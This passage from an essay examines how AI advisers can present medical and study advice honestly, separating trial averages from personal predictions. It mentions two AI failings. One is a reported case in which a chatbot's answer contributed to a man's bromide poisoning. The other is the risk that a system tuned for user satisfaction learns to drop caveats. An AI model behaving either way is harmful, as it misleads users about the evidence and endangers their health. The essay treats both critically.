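Someone who uses the same adviser for a year will share far more with it than participants did in five days or in a single conversation. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect of personalization could then be larger than the 4 points they found. That is plausible, because a chatbot with a long memory can fit its suggestions to someone's life much more closely. *Tailored to you* gives little support for this, since the memory group's willingness to take advice did not rise significantly faster than the control group's, but five days may be too short to tell. The effect could also fade if people try advice that was supposedly right for them and see no improvement.

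Some evidence suggests that people don't become more cautious when more is at stake. Luettgau and colleagues used AI models to judge how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each piece of advice was. More than 60% of people said they had followed even the highest-stakes advice. Of those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice they got. But the researchers did not assign people to serious or minor problems, and people who bring up severe problems may differ from others in many ways. Participants also came from the general population, and a filter replaced any harmful message before they saw it.

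Few of these decisions resembled a choice about surgery or a cancer drug. The volunteers in the pain study were healthy, and each burst of heat lasted nine seconds. Kim's participants answered medical questions that had no consequences for their own health. A patient with a serious illness may check the advice with a doctor, which would reduce the adviser's influence. Or she may be so eager for a treatment meant for her that the adviser influences her more.

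None of these experiments followed people long enough to see what happens when personal-sounding advice is wrong. If the user's blood pressure stays at 156 on a drug she was told would suit her, she might conclude the adviser was mistaken and ask her doctor about another. Or she might keep taking it for months because she believes it was chosen for her and must need more time.

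## What an AI adviser should say about the basis of its advice

If an AI adviser tells a user with gout that a drug suits her when it knows only the average result in trials, she may stay on the drug too long or ignore a better one. She can check whether the adviser has her age and diagnosis right, but she can't easily catch this mistake because she doesn't know where its figure for the drug's effect came from. The adviser should therefore tell her enough to judge how far to rely on that figure.

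This doesn't require a statistics lesson with every answer. The adviser should be able to state five things if she asks, and should volunteer any that might change what she does. For the 58-year-old whom the adviser told to expect a fall of 8 mm Hg on amlodipine, they are:

- Whose average it is. The 8 comes from adults with high blood pressure who took either amlodipine or a placebo in trials.
- How she resembles those people or differs from them. She is about the same age, but few of them had gout.
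- Which of her details changed the estimate. None did. Her gout changed the choice of drug, and her walk to work changed only a tip about when to take the pill.
- How much the effect varies between people, as far as anyone knows.
- What would show whether the drug is working for her.

The third is the hardest for a language model, because its explanation of how it reached a figure may be wrong. Developers can check by asking the model the same question many times, with and without a particular detail. If mentioning the walk to work moves the estimate from 8 to 10, and no trial supports that change, the model invented the adjustment.

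Doctors rarely explain any of this, but an AI adviser has stronger reasons to. A doctor who is too optimistic about a drug usually sees the patient again, measures her blood pressure and changes the prescription, whereas an AI adviser may never learn what happened. It also repeats its habits of wording to far more people than any doctor meets, and it can give more detail on request without delaying other patients.

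### A scale of claims

How personal a claim may sound should depend on the evidence behind it:

| What the adviser says | What it needs first |
|---|---|
| "I know of no study of this in people" | A proper search that found none |
| "On average in trials" | Randomized trials that compared the treatment with a stated alternative |
| "In people with your risk" | A risk model that predicts well for people like the user, and trial results on how the benefit changes with risk |
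| "In people with your gene" (or another characteristic) | A direct test of whether the effect differs with that characteristic, confirmed by later trials |
| "You improved after you started it" | The user's own records from before and after |
| "In your own repeated test" | Several randomized switches between the treatment and an alternative, combined with the group average |

"It will work for you" is not in the table, because almost no treatment has evidence that would support it.

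An AI adviser might make a claim about risk when discussing statins with a user. Suppose her risk of a heart attack over ten years is 12%, and statins cut that risk by a quarter, whatever a person's starting risk. The adviser can tell her that of 100 people with her risk, about 12 would have a heart attack in that time without the drug and about 9 with it. It should not tell her that she has a 3% chance of benefiting, because the drug might delay heart attacks for many more than three of these people, or prevent some heart attacks and cause others.

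Very few characteristics qualify for the claim about genes. The EGFR mutation in lung cancer does, and learning styles don't.

An adviser with access to a user's records will often be able to say, "You improved after you started it." This claim sounds the most personal but gives the least evidence about the treatment's effect, so the adviser should add that the improvement might have happened anyway.

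Even a repeated test needs careful wording. In the earlier example, the user's blood pressure was 15 mm Hg lower on the drug over three pairs of periods, but the best estimate of the drug's effect on her was about 8. An honest adviser would say, "Your pressure was lower on the drug all three times. Allowing for chance and for what the drug does in other people, it probably lowers your pressure by about 8, but the true figure could be from 2 to 15." So the claims lower in the table aren't always more certain, and a large trial's average can be a better guide than a short test in one person.

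### What developers and regulators ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. The current version dates from October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it is organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Telling a user which group of people an average comes from would serve both values.

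In the more detailed October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. The listed causes of uncertainty include "historical counterfactuals", and the blood pressure a user would have had without her drug is one. OpenAI also defined lying by omission as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". An adviser that presents a trial average as a personal forecast comes close to this, although the omission isn't deliberate if the adviser never considered the difference.

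Some of OpenAI's other rules could make it harder for models to explain the basis of their advice. Under the 2025 version, models were to avoid putting numbers on their uncertainty unless someone asked. That is sensible for a model's confidence in its own answer, since "I'm 83% sure" may mean very little. But models shouldn't apply the rule to trial results. A figure like "22 of 100 people on a placebo" is a fact about patients, and omitting it makes the answer vaguer but no more honest.

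The 2026 version also has new guidance on using memories and other context. According to the summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), the model should adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing, and work the information in silently or naturally where possible. Doing this silently is fine for a user's taste in restaurants, but if the model silently rules out a drug because its records list gout, a user whose records are wrong can't correct the mistake.

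A disclaimer doesn't solve the problem. For medical questions, the disclaimer specified in the 2025 version was a short statement that the model is not a professional, a suggestion to see one, or both. A user who reads "I'm not a doctor, but this drug will lower your pressure by 8" learns that the model isn't a doctor but not what the 8 is based on.

All these rules describe goals, and OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should also be calibrated, expressing as much confidence as the evidence supports and no more. But a model could be well calibrated about an average effect without mentioning that the effect is an average.

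US law comes closer to requiring a statement of the basis, but only for doctors. Since 2016, some software that recommends treatments to health professionals has been exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis for such recommendations". In its guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends describing the underlying data well enough for a doctor to judge whether they represent her patients. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption. A patient who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a drug may therefore get no explanation of the basis for its advice, even though patients need one more than doctors do.

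### A blood pressure drug

The three answers below are invented, but each makes a common mistake. The first is for the 58-year-old user:

> Based on your age, active lifestyle and salty diet, amlodipine is a great fit for you. You can expect your blood pressure to drop by 8 points.

A better answer would be:

> Amlodipine is a good drug to ask your doctor about first. In trials, it lowered the upper blood pressure reading by an average of 8 mm Hg more than a placebo did. Of 100 people like those in the trials, about 44 had an upper reading below 140 after two months on amlodipine, compared with about 22 on a placebo. Most were between 45 and 70, so you are fairly typical of them, though few had gout. Swollen ankles are a common side effect of amlodipine. I used your gout to choose the drug, because hydrochlorothiazide lowers blood pressure about as well on average but can trigger attacks.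 I'd need to know if your records are wrong about the gout. I didn't adjust the 8 mm Hg average for your age, diet or walking. People differ in which drug works best for them, and nothing in your records shows which is best for you. I suggest measuring your blood pressure every morning for a week before you start, and for another week after two months. If it is still high, you could ask your doctor about adding a second drug or switching to another type, such as lisinopril.

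The counts assume that readings at the end of the trials averaged 142 on the drug and 150 on the placebo, with a standard deviation of 13. The adviser should give both counts, because someone told only that "44 of 100 people reach a healthy level" could credit the drug with the 22 who would have reached it on a placebo.

The two weeks of readings will show whether her blood pressure is still too high, which she and her doctor need to know to decide on the next step, even though the readings won't show how much of any fall is due to the drug.

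Both the first answer and the rewritten one recommend amlodipine. The average is usually the right guide when nothing better is available, and Senn argues that in many cases the task is "to deliver better average medicine", because doctors rather than patients are the main source of variation in the system. The rewritten answer therefore opens with a recommendation. The two answers may lead to different actions if her pressure is still 156 two months later. A user who heard that amlodipine was a great fit may wait longer to call her doctor, whereas one who knows that people differ, and has a date for checking, has a reason to call.

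### An antidepressant

The next answer is for a man with moderate depression:

> The number needed to treat for antidepressants is about 10, so you have a 10% chance of responding. Given your age and your trouble sleeping, sertraline is your best option.

This turns a comparison between groups into one man's odds, which a number needed to treat can't provide. The answer could also put him off a treatment that might help, and then it names a drug as though his details had pointed to it. It could instead be:

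> Sertraline is a reasonable antidepressant to discuss with your doctor. Of 100 people like those in the trials, about 50 at least halved their symptom scores after two months on an antidepressant, compared with about 40 on a placebo. On average, people on the drug scored about 2 points better than people on the placebo, on a scale that runs to 52. The drug might help most people a little, or some people a lot and others not at all. The trials can't show which, so these figures don't mean that it works for only 10 people in 100. I can't tell from your age and sleep problems whether you would gain more or less than average. It would help to agree on a date with your doctor, perhaps six weeks after you start, to decide whether to continue, change the dose or try something else, such as therapy. If you feel better by then, some of the improvement may have come with time. It's best not to stop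 suddenly, because that can cause withdrawal symptoms. Thoughts of suicide can become more common in the first weeks, especially in people under 25, and if you have them, it's important to contact a doctor or a crisis line at once.

The counts match those in the simulated trial, where a drug lowered every patient's score by exactly 2 points, yet the number needed to treat was 10.

No practical test would show whether the drug is working for this man. Depression changes slowly, antidepressants take weeks to act, and repeatedly stopping one could cause withdrawal or a relapse. The adviser can still tell him when to review the decision, which is more useful than an estimate of his chances.

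The objection that belief in tailoring may itself help has some force here, because expectations affect mood. If hearing "your best bet" makes him feel better, an honest answer might remove that benefit. But the experiments with sham personalization give only thin evidence of such a benefit, and it depends on a false statement. OpenAI's 2025 rules did not allow its models to tell even white lies to make someone feel better. The adviser can instead encourage him honestly, for example by pointing out that about half of the people on the drug improved a great deal, and that he has other options if he doesn't improve.

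### A study method

The last answer is for a student learning Spanish vocabulary:

> You're a visual learner, so turning your words into diagrams will help you remember much more.

The rewritten answer recommends a different method:

> I suggest testing yourself with flashcards, including on words you already know. In a 2008 experiment, American college students learned 40 Swahili words. A week later, students who had kept testing themselves on every word remembered about 32. Those who had stopped testing themselves on a word once they got it right, but kept studying it, remembered about 14. These are averages, and I know of no good evidence that liking pictures changes which method works better. You can test this on yourself each week with two lists of 20 new words that look equally hard. You would flip a coin to decide which list to learn with flashcards, use diagrams for the other, and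 spend the same time on each. A week later, you would check how many words you remember from each list.

Jeffrey Karpicke and Henry Roediger ran the experiment. The student's own test is easy and safe, and she can use both methods in the same week, so a busy week affects both lists. If she does better with flashcards six weeks in a row, luck is unlikely to be the reason. That result wouldn't show how large the benefit is, but she only has to choose a method.

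Most people who ask how to learn vocabulary don't want to run an experiment, so one sentence is enough for them: "On average, students who test themselves remember more than students who reread, so try flashcards first." This advice is honest mainly because it includes "on average" and "try", which make clear that the result may not hold for every student.

### When a caveat is worth its length

People stop reading warnings that appear on every answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. In August 2026, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec. The two changes are compatible if models drop only the caveats that don't matter.

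OpenAI's 2025 rule about influencing behavior is a good way to tell useful caveats from useless ones. A caveat deserves space if a sensible user might act differently after reading it. She might choose another treatment, refuse to pay extra for a "personalized" one, check her progress sooner or give up on something that isn't working. "If your blood pressure is still above 140 after two months, ask about another drug" might change what she does, but "Results may vary" rarely will, because it applies to everything.

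The length should also depend on what a wrong choice would cost:

- If someone asks whether to take a walk after dinner, the adviser can simply write that a walk lowers blood sugar a little on average. If it doesn't help her, she has still had a walk.
- A supplement that costs $60 a month deserves a sentence on whose average the benefit comes from and another on when to stop buying it.
- For a drug with serious side effects, the adviser should give counts for benefits and harms and describe how the user differs from the people in the trials.
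- For surgery, it should cover all five points without waiting for questions, because she can't try the operation and then go back.

Caveats can also do harm, because they may lead some people to refuse a drug that would have helped them. An adviser should therefore state plainly what it knows. The figure of 8 for amlodipine is reliable as an average, and the rewritten answer gives it without hedging. The caveat should be about how well that average applies to the user, which is the uncertain part.

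### Letting a model suggest and a trial decide

Where a repeated test is feasible, an adviser could help the user run one as well as describe its evidence. Konigorski and colleagues propose a system in which a model trained on population data ranks the possible treatments and estimates how uncertain the ranking is. An N-of-1 trial then tests the top-ranked treatments in the user, and the system combines the user's results with its starting estimates.

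Their example is an imaginary patient, Alice, who has migraines on 12 days a month. The model (with invented numbers) ranks four options:

| Option | Predicted efficacy | Probability of being the best of the four | Test it in Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium supplement | 0.72 | 30% | Yes |
| Regular sleep | 0.68 | 32% | Yes |
| Propranolol | 0.65 | 15% | No |
| Less caffeine | 0.61 | 23% | No |

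The trial includes any option with a probability above 25%. Over six two-week periods, Alice tries magnesium, regular sleep and a placebo twice each, in random order, and records her migraines. At the end, the system might report a 90% probability that magnesium prevents at least two of her migraine days a month, and a 70% probability that regular sleep does.

The proposal fits the scale of claims well. The adviser can offer only averages before the trial, perhaps for people like Alice, but afterwards it has evidence from her own repeated test. The adviser would also tell her in advance what would count as success, which most advice does not do.

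Konigorski and colleagues cite response rates of 40–60% in migraine trials as a sign that people respond very differently, but such rates can't show this, as the paracetamol example demonstrated. Their rule for starting a trial would also trigger one for a treatment that was already 95% likely to be the best, when the result would almost certainly change nothing. A trial is most useful when two safe options seem about equally good and the result could change the choice. Under the same rule, Alice never tests propranolol, although in reality it has the strongest trial evidence of the four for preventing migraines.

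The trial is also too short to support the confidence in the example. Alice spends 28 days on each option. Even if her migraines were independent from day to day, chance alone would give the difference between two options a standard error of nearly 4 days a month. Magnesium would have to eliminate more than 6 of her 12 migraine days for her own results to make a saving of at least two days 90% likely. With a smaller improvement, much of the 90% would come from the model's starting estimate. The adviser should then tell her how much of its conclusion rests on her own results and how much on other people's.

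Konigorski and colleagues sort treatments by risk. Users could test lifestyle changes and supplements on themselves after giving informed consent, and common medications with a clinician's oversight. For surgery and chemotherapy, the model could only suggest ideas for researchers to test in randomized trials. The system would also check each suggestion against a list of what is unsafe for that patient, and would stop a trial if symptoms passed a preset limit.

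### The man who replaced salt with bromide

A published case shows why these checks have to come before any test. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He found plenty of advice on cutting down on sodium but none on chloride, so he decided to remove chloride from his diet as a "personal experiment". He read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, then bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

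He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per liter, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He recovered over three weeks and was still well two weeks after leaving.

The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody knows exactly what he asked or what it answered. The doctors suspect the answer was about other uses of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked an older model, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer contained a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

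Asking whose average the advice rested on might have protected this man where a caveat about averages would not, because no trial had tested sodium bromide as a replacement for table salt. The claim that bromide can replace chloride may be true in chemistry or cleaning, and it became dangerous only when he applied it to his diet. An adviser that had to begin with "I know of no study of this in people" would have given him a reason to stop, and one that asked what the replacement was for could have warned him.

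A better experiment would not have helped either. The body takes about 12 days to clear half of a dose of bromide, so in a trial that alternated two-week periods with and without it, the bromide would have built up and stayed in his body through the periods without it. The harm also affected his judgment. He believed that his neighbor was poisoning him, so he couldn't be relied on to rate his own symptoms or to notice that he should stop.

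Sorting treatments by type, as Konigorski and colleagues do, might also have failed to catch the danger, because replacing one salt with another looks like a change of diet, which belongs in the lowest risk group. A list of dangers specific to this patient would not have included bromide, because he had no medical history and that amount of bromide is bad for anyone. Before suggesting a self-test, an adviser should therefore confirm that people have taken the same substance, at a similar dose and for a similar purpose, without serious harm.

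Current chatbots seem to handle this question better. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put it to four of them, and none made the same mistake. He thinks the problem now is what they leave out. Users have a harder time noticing omissions than errors, which is another reason to give them a short list of things they can ask for. When Live Science contacted OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions. The man was healthy and trying to eat better, so he could have read those terms and reasonably thought they didn't apply to him.

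### An experiment to test the wording

Nobody has shown that the longer answers above lead to better decisions. A trial could find out by recruiting people whose doctors have just prescribed amlodipine, so that the wording affects only how they understand and use a drug they were going to receive anyway. An AI adviser would give each person one of three randomly chosen explanations:

1. The drug is a good fit for you, with several of your details mentioned.
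2. A single sentence with the average effect and a date for checking your blood pressure.
3. The full version, with counts, the details that changed the advice, and what to do if the drug isn't enough.

The first and third explanations should be equally long, so that length can't explain a difference between them. All three groups would get the same safety information.

The main outcome should be something that matters to patients, such as the share of people who still have high blood pressure after three months and have not contacted a doctor about it. The researchers should count this among everyone in each group. If they looked only at people with high readings, they might compare different kinds of people, because the wording could also affect who takes the pills. Suppose 56% of each group still have high readings, and the full explanation raises the share of those people who contact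 a doctor from 40% to 50%. The main outcome would then fall from about 34% to 28%. Detecting that difference 80% of the time takes about 1,100 people per group, or roughly 4,400 in total if a quarter drop out.

The researchers should also ask people whether a neighbor with a different diet would have received the same estimate, to test whether they understood that the estimate was an average. Satisfaction is a poor measure of success, because in the study of personalized research summaries, how much readers liked a summary was almost unrelated to how well they understood it. Konigorski and colleagues also suggest that a system could try different communication styles on each user and judge them partly by satisfaction and engagement. That calls for caution, because such a system might learn to leave out the caveats.

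The trial should also record who starts the drug, who keeps taking it and how far their blood pressure falls, because critics of honest wording make predictions about these outcomes. If people who hear that the drug is a good fit take it more regularly and have lower blood pressure as a result, honest wording has a drawback, and developers would have to look for truthful wording that works as well. If the full explanation puts people off the drug, it needs to be clearer or shorter. If the single sentence works as well as the full explanation, advisers should use the sentence and give the rest to people who ask.
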